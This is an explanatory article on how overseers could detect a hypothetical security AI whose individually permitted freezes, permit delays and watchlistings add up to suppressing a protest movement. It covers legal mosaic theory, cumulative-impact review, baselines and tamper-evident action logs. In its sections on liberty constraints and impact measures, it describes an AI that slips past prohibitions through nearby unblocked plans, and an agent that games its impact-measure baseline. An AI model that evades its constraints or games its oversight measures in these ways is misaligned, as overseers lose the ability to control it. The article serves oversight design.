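# Detecting when a security AI's permitted actions add up to suppression

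## What cumulative suppression is and why checks on single acts miss it

Cumulative suppression is a serious loss of liberty that results from many acts together, none of which breaks a rule when judged on its own. Governments and police forces can cause it, and so could a security AI, meaning an AI system given the task of preventing serious harm, such as terrorist attacks, and powers that can restrict what people do. Its operators would normally give it rules to protect civil liberties and check each of its acts against them. The system could pass every check while the people living under it gradually lost the ability to protest, publish or organise.

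No AI system with so broad a mandate is known to be in use, so most of the evidence on detecting cumulative suppression comes from police forces, intelligence agencies, whole governments and today's more limited AI agents.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a country gives a national security AI three powers. It may freeze a bank account for up to 14 days if the payments resemble terrorist financing. It may delay a protest permit for up to 10 days if it finds a safety risk. If a person has sent money to a frozen account, it may add them to a watchlist, which brings extra questioning at airports. Every act needs a written reason, and a human reviewer can reverse it.

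Suppose a movement forms against a new mining law. Its treasurer receives 4,000 small donations in a week. Some terrorist groups also raise money this way, so a security AI freezes the account for 12 days. The movement now cannot pay the stewards that the permit rules require, so the AI delays its permit by nine days, and parliament votes before the march can happen. The AI also adds two organisers to the watchlist because they had sent money to the treasurer. When supporters hear about this, some stop donating. Over eight months the AI makes 31 freezes, 14 permit delays and 60 watchlist entries of this kind, and the movement gives up holding marches.

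Each of those 105 files contains a written reason, a time limit and a rule that allows the act. Nobody banned a march or punished a speech. Each act was a permitted act, meaning one that breaks no rule when a reviewer judges it alone.

### Liberty constraints and the nearest unblocked strategy

The obvious safeguard is a liberty constraint, a rule that forbids the security AI from certain acts against protected freedoms, such as banning a lawful assembly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, explained a general weakness of such prohibitions in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital.

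If a system searches for the plan that best serves its goal and its designers penalise that plan, the search tends to return the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people happy, which plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every listed drug, it starts work on a new one. If they ban the AI from forcing drugs on people, it plans for an outside machine to do so, then for humans to be paid to do it, and then for an advertising campaign for heroin.

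Yudkowsky expects this pattern when three conditions hold. The system selects actions by their results, or searches in some similar way. The setting is too complex for anyone to list every plan close to a forbidden one, which is why the problem does not arise in noughts and crosses. And the designers cannot write down exactly what they value. A security AI that planned towards a goal would probably meet all three. If a rule forbids the invented system to ban a march, it can delay the march until after the parliamentary vote, with much the same effect. If a second rule caps the delay, the system may be able to start a new one by requesting a fresh safety plan.

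This is an argument, not an experimental result. Its best support on Arbital comes from human behaviour. When the law bans a profitable practice, firms often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the wording. A commenter on the entry objected that the argument counts mainly against one design, an AI that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, and that sensible engineers would not build it. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would behave the same way once someone worked out their details.

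Yudkowsky would rather confine an AI to approved kinds of action than forbid some kinds and allow everything else. That would prevent many surprises, but it would not have protected the invented protest movement. Freezes, delays and watchlist entries were all on the approved list, and approving a kind of action does not limit how often the system uses it, or on whom.

The same result can arise without any evasion. In the example, the freeze left the movement without stewards, the lack of stewards justified the delay, and the frozen account put the organisers on the watchlist. Each step was a reasonable response to the file in front of the system, and nothing in the system targeted the movement. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, similarly argue that a chatbot's individually acceptable outputs may add up to serious harm even when both the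 user and the system pursue reasonable goals. They propose this as a mechanism to investigate and do not claim to have shown that it happens. They also point out that it is a mistake to call a system safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable, and this applies equally to a security AI.

An overseer who looks only for a hidden motive will therefore miss the accidental cases. The pattern itself needs measuring, whatever produced it.

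### How small acts add up

Permitted acts can add up by repeatedly affecting one person, by affecting many people a little each, or by closing off one alternative after another. The moral philosophy of the first two is well developed, and much of it goes back to a pair of imaginary cases in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In Parfit's Bad Old Days case, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes, but by the end is in severe pain. Repeated freezes of one journalist's account would add up in the same way. If each freeze can last at most 14 days, six freezes of 12 days each are within the limit but shut the account for 72 days in total.

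In Parfit's second version, each of the Harmless Torturers presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. A security AI would come close to this if it added two days to every permit application in the country. Few applicants would have much reason to complain, but some protests would happen too late to matter.

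No single act looks wrong in these cases because the effect of each is too small to notice. Suppose a thousand turns of a switch together cause someone pain, though he cannot notice the effect of any one turn. Then at least one of two common assumptions is false: that a pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer could notice the change, or that if each step in a series leaves the pain no worse than the step before, the last step leaves it no worse than the first. Parfit, who makes the argument with drops of water for thirsty men, rejects the first and accepts that some harms are too small to notice. Someone who rejects the second must still admit that acts can together make a pain worse when none of them does so alone. On either view, it is a mistake to clear an act merely because its own effect is imperceptible. Parfit advises asking whether the act belongs to a set of acts that together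 harm people.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), replying to Parfit, agreed with this conclusion but found the three main arguments for it highly questionable. Those arguments matter less for a security AI, because a frozen account is a harm its owner certainly notices. Parfit makes the same point about small but perceptible effects, for which the problem is mostly arithmetic. The burden is the total weight of restrictions on a person, a group or a population over a stated period. If a reviewer passes every act that weighs less than some limit *t*, then *n* acts can pass with a total weight of almost *n* × *t*, and the rule places no limit on *n*.

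Unlike the Harmless Torturers, the security AI is one agent, so an overseer can hold it responsible for the sum of its acts without a theory of group responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when banks, police and courts are restricting the same movement at the same time. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a Single Torturer turns the switch once on victims already in pain from natural causes. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but knew many people who disagreed.

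When an AI closes alternatives one by one, the effect of each act depends on what is already closed, so this pattern fits neither of the main cases. Suppose the invented movement can meet in the main square, in a park, in a rented hall or online. The AI delays the permit for the square, then blocks the park, then the hall, and each time the reviewer can truthfully write that the movement has somewhere else to meet. Then the AI freezes the account that pays for the website. This last act is no harsher than the others, but it ends the meetings. If the reviewer scores each act by the options it leaves open, the first three score close to zero, and even a careful sum of the scores understates the loss.

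Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary is a real case of government measures working in combination. In *Gábor Attila Tóth and Ellen Hinsey in Dialogue*, an interview that followed Orbán's election defeat in April 2026, the constitutional scholar Tóth lists a compliant parliament, the replacement of judges, control over much of the media and a permanent state of emergency. He calls them "interconnected elements of an autocratic system" rather than isolated defects. Several of these measures were large on their own, so Hungary is a better example of measures interacting than of small measures adding up.

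### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

In February and March 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over a closely related problem. Anthropic's model, Claude, was running on the Pentagon's classified networks under a contract that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) explains why Anthropic's chief executive refused the department on surveillance. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei calls these scattered data "individually innocuous", but powerful AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He thinks this is legal only because the law has not kept up with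 the technology. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, quotes an interview in which he said that closing the gap is the job of Congress.

The Pentagon had serious arguments of its own, most of them made by its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. He said that federal law and Pentagon policy already forbid the uses that worried Anthropic, and that the department had offered to acknowledge those laws in writing, according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He also argued that in a democracy Congress, the president and the agencies make policy, and that a supplier should not add rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). His practical objection was that Anthropic kept offering exceptions for particular scenarios, while he could not predict every military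 use of AI for the next 20 years, as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon's proposed wording would have let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

Anthropic's key term, "mass surveillance," also has no settled meaning in American law, as Lawfare pointed out. Some mass surveillance is plainly legal, such as filming everyone who comes to the Pentagon's door and comparing their faces with those of known terrorists.

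Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge acts separately, as the "all lawful purposes" standard does, or by what they add up to, which was Amodei's objection. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the government does not treat its purchases of commercial data as surveillance, even where courts would require a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over similar records. In 2020, the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Language models can also infer political views from text that never states them, so an analyst could ask which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest. Because each purchase and query is lawful, an official can sincerely deny conducting mass surveillance.

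The courts have not settled that question. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, and Anthropic sued. In August Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. These rulings concern the blacklisting, and Lin had written earlier that the extent of "all lawful uses" was not for the court to answer in that litigation. The Cato Institute (2026) agreed, because it thinks Congress should decide the matter.

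The dispute was about gathering information, which does not by itself stop anyone from protesting. But the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) told the appeals court that AI tools working on such large datasets can "chill speech".

### What an overseer can measure

Self-censorship is withholding lawful speech or conduct for fear of consequences. Self-censorship caused by a law, a threat or surveillance is called a chilling effect. In the invented example, some supporters stopped donating after they heard about the watchlist. The security AI did nothing to them, so a record of its acts would not show that they had stopped donating.

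An overseer therefore needs several kinds of evidence. From an action log, which records what the system did, to whom, on what grounds and with what result, the overseer can see how the burden is growing and who bears it. In surveys, people can report what they have stopped saying or doing. Liberty indices, such as those published by the research institute V-Dem and the organisation Freedom House, score the freedoms of a whole country. They rely on expert coding, which converts the judgements of country specialists into scores on a fixed scale. All of these measures need a baseline, an earlier or hypothetical state to compare the present with. If liberty has declined, the overseer still has to work out how much of the decline the security AI caused, which is called attribution. The system or its operators may also game a measure by improving the result without improving what it is meant to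 measure.

Li and colleagues expect slow harm to be hard to detect because no single event draws attention to it, other causes are at work at the same time, and someone has to choose which outcome to measure, over what period and against what baseline. They add that these difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent.

An overseer can also raise a false alarm, which may lead it to restrain a system that was preventing real attacks, or miss real suppression, which then continues. If the overseer of the invented AI raises the alarm whenever freezes double within a year, a genuine wave of terrorist financing will set it off. If the overseer waits until freezes triple within a year, they could grow by half every year without triggering the alarm, and after four years there would be about five times as many.

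## Choosing the liberties, the baseline and the limit

Both of those alarms use the previous year as their baseline. Before measuring anything, an overseer has to choose a baseline, which liberties to count, whose liberties to count, what period to cover, and how much loss is too much. Each choice can change the verdict even if the security AI's actions stay the same. It is safer to make these choices before the system starts work, because later its operators will know which ones make it look good.

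### Which liberties, whose, and over what period

It is better to start from the system's powers and ask which liberties each can reduce, directly or indirectly, than to work down an existing list of rights. One obvious list is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined. It protects peaceful assembly, association, expression, privacy and freedom of movement, among other things, but it contains no right to property. An overseer who relied on it could therefore leave out account freezes, and in the invented example a freeze stopped the movement from paying its stewards.

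Averages hide burdens that fall on a few people. If the invented country has 10 million adults, the 60 watchlist entries cover 0.0006% of them, too few to show up in any national figure. If the movement has 300 active members, the same entries cover a fifth of them. An overseer therefore needs figures for individuals and groups as well as for the population.

The counting period matters in the same way. A nine-day permit delay is about 2.5% of a year, but in the example it used up all the time left before parliament voted. An overseer looking only at annual totals would miss this, so the overseer should also count over the periods in which protest can still affect a decision, such as the weeks before a vote or an election.

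### How courts have added up lawful acts

Courts face these questions when police combine several lawful measures against one person. German lawyers use the term "additive interference" for the combined effect of such measures, which may restrict a basic right more than the constitution allows even if each measure is permissible on its own. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea in 2005 to a man suspected of taking part in bombings, whom investigators had tracked by GPS while also filming his front door and tapping phones. The court found no violation, but it held that prosecutors must know of every measure in force against a person, so that somebody can judge the total, and that surveillance complete enough to yield a full profile of someone's life would be unlawful. *Konzept für ein periodisches Überwachungsbarometer* (Poscher, Kilchling and colleagues, 2021) cites an evaluation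 of German federal police powers that found several cases with more than 50 covert measures each, and one with 426.

Five years later the court applied similar reasoning to the whole population. The law under review required telephone and internet companies to keep six months of traffic data on nearly everyone, showing who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010), the judges accepted that such retention could be constitutional, but struck down this version because its safeguards were too weak. On the total amount of surveillance, they added that the state may not record everything citizens do in exercising their freedoms, and that once this retention is in place, there is "considerably less leeway" for other data collection without specific grounds.

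The second remark implies that approving one surveillance measure leaves less room for the next. The court did not say how much surveillance is allowed in total or how much of that total the traffic data had used. Its members also disagreed about how serious this one measure was. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* points out that the majority called the interference particularly serious, while one dissenting judge called it minor. The ruling prompted calls for a running account of all state surveillance, and researchers in Freiburg are now developing one, called a "surveillance barometer".

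American courts traditionally examined each police step separately under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If no single step was a search, the amendment did not apply. The mosaic theory is the view that steps that are not searches individually can together amount to one. A federal appeals court adopted it in 2010, in a case about police who had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that a stranger might see any one of the driver's trips, but practically nobody would see all of a month's trips, and the whole month reveals habits that no single trip does (Kerr, 2012, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*). In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court majority decided the same case on the narrower ground that attaching the device was a trespass, but five of the nine justices supported some form of mosaic reasoning.

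In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's phone location records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) extended this reasoning to surveillance of a whole city. Planes had photographed most of Baltimore about once a second in daylight, at a resolution that showed people only as dots. A federal appeals court held that using the images without a warrant was unconstitutional, because police could combine them with other records to identify people and work out their movements over many days.

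One judge in the GPS case, David Sentelle, objected that if watching a car once on a public road infringes no right, then neither does watching it many times, according to Lawfare. His objection doesn't apply under German law, which counts each collection, storage, comparison and transfer of telecommunications data as an interference in its own right, so the court is adding up interferences. It also doesn't apply to an overseer who adds up account freezes, because each freeze is a harm on its own.

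Kerr, who named the mosaic theory, accepted its aim but argued that courts could not say when a series of police actions adds up to a search. If 28 days of tracking is too much, is 14? If a device records for one hour a day over 28 days, does that count as 28 days or 28 hours? Suppose the limit is seven days, and police track someone for five days, then for three more a few years later. Does the count start again? Do state and federal investigations count together? Kerr expected the technology to be obsolete by the time judges had worked out the answers. He wanted courts to rule that a technique is always a search or never one, and to leave finer rules to legislatures.

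Supporters replied that vague standards are common in this area of law and that it is the job of judges to settle hard cases. Kerr found this reply inadequate. But a vague boundary still leaves clear cases on either side. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) gives the example of tracking a car, which might require a warrant if it lasts three months even if it would not for three minutes. Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, proposed a statute with set periods, such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Under Kerr's own approach, courts tighten or loosen the rules to restore an earlier balance between police power and privacy. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, calls this approach "virtually unfalsifiable" as an account of what courts do, since it fits a judge who applies an old rule as well as one who makes a new rule.

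In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the problem for phones by declining to set any minimum period. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned about two hours of location data that police had obtained from Google after a bank robbery. The government argued that so short a period should not count, but the court disagreed. Some of its reasons resemble Kerr's questions. For example, if the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice.

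The theory's central question has already come up again in cases about cameras that read number plates. Smalley (2026) reported in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that courts had consistently allowed police to search the records without a warrant, because the cameras do not follow a driver minute by minute. On 1 October, however, a federal judge in Oklahoma excluded a month of such records, which included more than 50 sightings of one car in several states. Sanders (2026) reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that a federal judge in Alabama found the Oklahoma judge's reasoning unpersuasive in November. The law therefore remains unsettled on whether observations that are lawful individually can together require a warrant.

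An overseer is better placed than a court because it can set numerical limits in advance. It could decide that nobody's account may be frozen for more than 20 days in any 365, that freezes by every agency count towards the total, and that a gap between freezes does not restart the count. That rule would not have allowed all six 12-day freezes of the journalist's account. The 20-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but everyone can know it beforehand.

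A limit for the whole population is harder to justify. Poscher and colleagues doubt that legal scholarship alone can set an absolute ceiling on surveillance, so they propose comparing levels across places and times. The authorities could then be obliged to explain a large rise. For a security AI, this suggests hard caps on what any one person may suffer and a threshold for the population that triggers a review.

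### Cumulative impact in environmental review

Environmental regulators have more practice than courts in adding up small harms. Under rules that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978, US federal agencies had to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. The rules covered cumulative impacts from actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant". Agencies also could not make a project look insignificant by breaking it into small parts.

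A federal appeals court applied the rule against splitting in *Thomas v. Peterson*, a 1985 case about a logging road in an Idaho national forest. The Forest Service had assessed the road separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. The court ordered the agency to assess them together, because the road was needed to remove the timber and made no sense without it. A similar rule for the invented security AI would put the freeze and the permit delay in one file, because the delay depended on the freeze, and a reviewer would have to assess their combined effect on the march. The requirement to include other actors' projects is just as useful, since a movement whose bank has already closed its account is less able to cope with a permit delay.

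The federal definition is no longer in force. The first Trump administration dropped it in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 the council withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act. The act still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects, but each agency now relies on its own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies must study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it held that the regulator approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to assess the extra oil drilling and refining the line might encourage, and it told lower courts to defer to agencies on such matters. California's environmental guidelines use almost the same definition of cumulative impact as the old federal rules.

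Even at its strongest, the federal procedure required an agency only to study the harm and publish its findings, and the agency could still approve the project. Reviews often took years, so no overseer could conduct one for every freeze, but it could conduct one every year, or whenever the burden on a group passes a threshold.

### Fixed, rolling and no-action baselines

Suppose that people's freedom to protest in the invented country falls by 2% a year, and that the overseer raises an alarm if it drops by more than 5% in any year. The alarm never sounds, but after 15 years people have lost about 26% of their original freedom to protest (1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 0.26).

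The overseer here uses a rolling baseline, which moves forward each year. A longer window catches slower declines, but every window will miss a decline that is slow enough. Over three years the loss is 5.9%, which would set off the alarm, but a loss of 1.5% a year would not, and it would remove 20% in 15 years. People's sense of what is normal can shift in the same way. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so failed to notice how much had been lost before then. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

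With a fixed baseline, the overseer compares every year with the same starting point. A 5% limit on the total loss would trigger an alarm in the third year. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the overseer chose 2020, when many governments banned gatherings because of COVID-19, almost any later year would look free. A fixed baseline also keeps counting an old loss forever, even if voters have knowingly accepted it, which makes a new loss harder to see. A legislature that wants to reset the baseline should do so openly, and the overseer should keep publishing the comparison with the old one.

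Neither baseline separates the system's effects from everyone else's, so the overseer has to estimate what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Suppose freedom to protest has fallen from 100 to 80, and would have fallen to 90 anyway because of a new public order law. The system is then responsible for half the loss.

It is unclear, though, what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Perhaps no one would have frozen any accounts, or perhaps a police unit would have frozen twice as many. The operators might even argue that, without the system, a terrorist attack would have led to emergency laws and pushed the figure down to 60, so the system saved 20 points of freedom. They could be right, but nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. If the alarm depended on this comparison, the operators could always silence it with a frightening enough story. The overseer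 should use the fixed and rolling baselines to detect a loss, then use the no-action baseline to work out who caused it.

### The same choice in AI impact measures

AI safety researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing damage that their instructions did not mention. An impact measure is a penalty that reduces an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world. To calculate it, designers have to choose a baseline to compare the changed world with.

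Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), measured impact by the situations that an agent makes harder to reach. If *S* is the set of all possible states of the agent's world, *s*ₜ its present state and *b*ₜ the baseline state, the penalty is

(1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*ₜ, *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ, *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *s* in *S*, and *R* is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the more quickly the agent can get from one state to another. If the agent breaks a vase, it can never again reach any state with an intact vase, so the penalty is large. If it moves the vase, it can move it back, so the penalty is small.

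They showed how the baseline could change an agent's behaviour in simple simulated worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent had a reason to prevent changes it should have left alone, such as a person eating sushi from a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the belt, then put it back and let it break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A security AI with this second baseline might foil an attack that would have closed the main square, and then close the square itself.

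Their remedy was a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the current state of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used the same comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, which could even be chosen at random.

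Like a rolling baseline, a stepwise baseline leaves out past damage. It can still catch slow damage, because the agent receives a penalty for each small step and the penalties add up. The 2% losses would go unpenalized only if the designers ignored every penalty below some threshold. But once a security AI has frozen an account, leaving it frozen adds no further penalty, since doing nothing would have the same result. Under Turner's measure, releasing the account could even bring a penalty, because increases in ability count as well as decreases.

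Both measures also track what the agent can still do, while an overseer of liberties needs to know what people can still do. The tests were in small artificial worlds, where a computer could work out the consequences of each action. The tests are useful here mainly as a warning about incentives. If the overseer's measure becomes part of what the security AI optimises, the choice of baseline will affect what the AI does.

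### Burden and justification

Someone may object that this method counts only burdens, not benefits. If freezing 31 accounts prevented a bombing, the freezes may have been justified, and a chart of rising burden would make a successful system look oppressive.

The objection is right that a burden can be justified. The German judges who called data retention a particularly serious interference also accepted that it could be proportionate. In German law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable for a legitimate purpose, necessary (meaning that no milder measure would work as well), and not excessive relative to its benefit. A court cannot apply the last part of that test without some idea of how heavy the burden is. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* therefore includes lawful and proportionate measures in its count, since they also leave people with less space free from surveillance.

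Subtracting the security benefit and publishing only the difference would be a mistake, though. The measured burden would then fall whenever the authorities raised their estimate of the threat, even if just as many accounts were frozen. The subtraction would also hide who bears the burden. Jeremy Waldron pointed out in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) that talk of balancing liberty and security often means reducing a minority's liberty for the majority's security. In the invented example, the whole country may be slightly safer, while one movement has lost its marches.

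The overseer needs to add up the benefits as carefully as the burdens. A reviewer who approves each of the 31 freezes because it might help to stop an attack may be counting the benefit of stopping the same attack 31 times. If the first three freezes had already cut off the money, the other 28 added to the burden and did almost nothing for security. To check, the overseer has to compare the total burden with the total benefit, and then ask how much security would be lost if the system did less.

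## Keeping an action log that can be added up

An overseer can make that comparison only if the security AI records enough about each act. The 105 files in the invented example contain only what a reviewer needs to judge each act alone. Nothing requires the system to note that the account holder, the permit applicant and the watchlisted organisers belong to the same movement, so an overseer who searched the files for acts against that movement might find none.

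### What each entry needs

The table gives a fuller entry for the 12-day freeze of the treasurer's account. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry for the freeze | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Account freeze | Count the acts of each kind |
| People and groups affected | Account holder 5127; the movement against the mining law | Add up the burden on each person and group |
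| Liberty touched | Association, assembly, use of property | Total the losses to each freedom |
| Legal ground | Rule 8 (payments resembling terrorist financing), with a written reason | See which rules produce most of the burden |
| Duration | 3 March, 09:00, to 15 March, 09:00 | Add up the days and compare them with the date of a vote |
| Alternatives considered | Asking for donors' names; limiting withdrawals | Check whether a milder act would have worked |
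| Outcome | No terrorist link found; stewards unpaid | Compare the burden with the benefit |
| Chain of delegation | Payment-screening program, security AI, bank; approved by reviewer 4 | Find out who was responsible |

Existing log designs for AI agents cover only part of this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields: the action the agent intended, the rules that a program checked it against, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the information the agent relied on, the software versions, and who delegated the task. These fields are meant for disputes such as who was to blame when a coding agent deleted a company's database, so none of them records whose freedom an action restricted, or which freedom.

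Entries also need links to one another. If the entry for the permit delay doesn't point to the freeze that led to it, an overseer has to guess that the two are connected. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Agents* that current agents' records usually show what each step did but not what it relied on.

If the AI adds 60 people to a watchlist in one operation, the log should contain 60 entries with a shared decision number, so that an overseer can count both people and decisions. The overseer needs both counts because one can rise while the other falls. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, counts a court order covering four surveillance targets as one order and four targets (ODNI, 2026). From 2024 to 2025, the number of orders for one group of surveillance powers fell from 342 to 278, while the estimated number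 of targets rose from 602 to 606.

Ordinary logs record what a system does, so they tend to miss burdens caused by inaction. If a permit application sits unanswered for nine days, there may be no event to record. The log therefore needs an entry that opens when the application arrives and closes when the applicant gets an answer. It also needs an entry for each refusal, such as when the system denies an organiser's request to come off the watchlist.

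Reduced visibility is even easier to miss. A security AI with influence over social media could push a movement's posts so far down people's feeds that hardly anyone saw them. The AI would not have deleted anything, and the movement might never find out. The log would need an estimate of how many people would have seen the posts otherwise. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, since it requires platforms to give users reasons when they demote a post.

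### When a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues propose five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's behaviour. They call these dimensions of auditability.

- Action recoverability: the auditor can reconstruct what happened. A log that says "account frozen" without saying which account covers the act but does not make it recoverable.
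- Lifecycle coverage: the log includes retries, approvals and handovers as well as the final act. If a reviewer rejected a freeze and the AI resubmitted it with a new reason, the auditor needs to see both attempts.
- Policy checkability: the log contains enough information to decide whether the act broke a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace the act back through every program and person involved.
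- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the record without being noticed.

They also proved a simple result about policy checkability. If even one of the fields a rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry, the log cannot show whether the system obeyed the rule, however many entries it has. The correct verdict is then "undecidable". They admit that this is "not a deep result", but it has large practical consequences. To check the 20-day cap on account freezes, an overseer needs to know when each freeze ended. If the log gives only the start date and the 14-day maximum, the overseer cannot check the cap or any other rule that depends on real durations.

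The result applies only to rules that a program can check mechanically, such as the 20-day cap. Somebody has to judge whether a rule against preventing a movement from influencing a vote has been broken, and the log can only supply facts for that judgment.

Tests by Nian and colleagues suggest that this much recording would barely slow an urgent system down. Their program, Aegis, intercepts each action of an AI agent, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record before letting it proceed. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The researchers were testing their own program, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. Still, a delay this short doesn't matter when a freeze lasts for days.

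Filling in the fields is harder. Aegis can copy an account number from an instruction to a bank, but the instruction does not show that a protest movement depends on the account. Aegis is also more reliable at recording which program carried out an action than at recording the chain of delegation behind it. If several AI agents share the work, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should have to combine their logs.

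### Making changes visible

A log is of little use if the operators can quietly rewrite it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't linked cryptographically. Level 2 adds hash chaining, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered level 2 or level 3 protection.

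A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint. Suppose a log contains a 12-day freeze, a nine-day permit delay and a 14-day freeze. To calculate a toy fingerprint for each entry, we multiply the number of days by 7, add three times the previous fingerprint (0 for the first entry) and keep the last two digits. Now suppose an operator changes 12 days to 2 to make the first freeze look shorter.

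| Entry | Original days | Original fingerprint | Altered days | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, freeze | 12 | 84 | 2 | 14 |
| 2, permit delay | 9 | 15 | 9 | 05 |
| 3, freeze | 14 | 43 | 14 | 13 |

The operator altered only the first entry, but all three fingerprints changed. An overseer who had written down the number 43 would know that somebody had changed the log. The toy formula is easy to cheat because many different logs end in 43. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

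An operator who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 log entries. In their tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. A simpler option for an overseer of a national system could be to have the latest fingerprint sent to a court every hour. Entries added since the last fingerprint was sent could still be altered without detection.

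Hash chaining protects only what is in the log. It can't reveal that the system wrote a false entry or left one out. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their aims.

### The FBI searches that nobody counted

The FBI's searches of intelligence data are a real example of actions missing from a log. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. FBI staff may search these communications for an American's name, phone number or email address, and since 2018 the law has required a record of every such search term.

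The published estimates below for years up to 2024 come from *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general. The figure for 2025 comes from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet.

| Year (to the end of November for 2020–2024) | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
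| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the rise in 2021 came from large batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers. The steep fall began late that year. Until then, FBI systems had searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, so some staff had searched it without meaning to. The FBI reversed that setting and required a lawyer's approval before large batches of searches.

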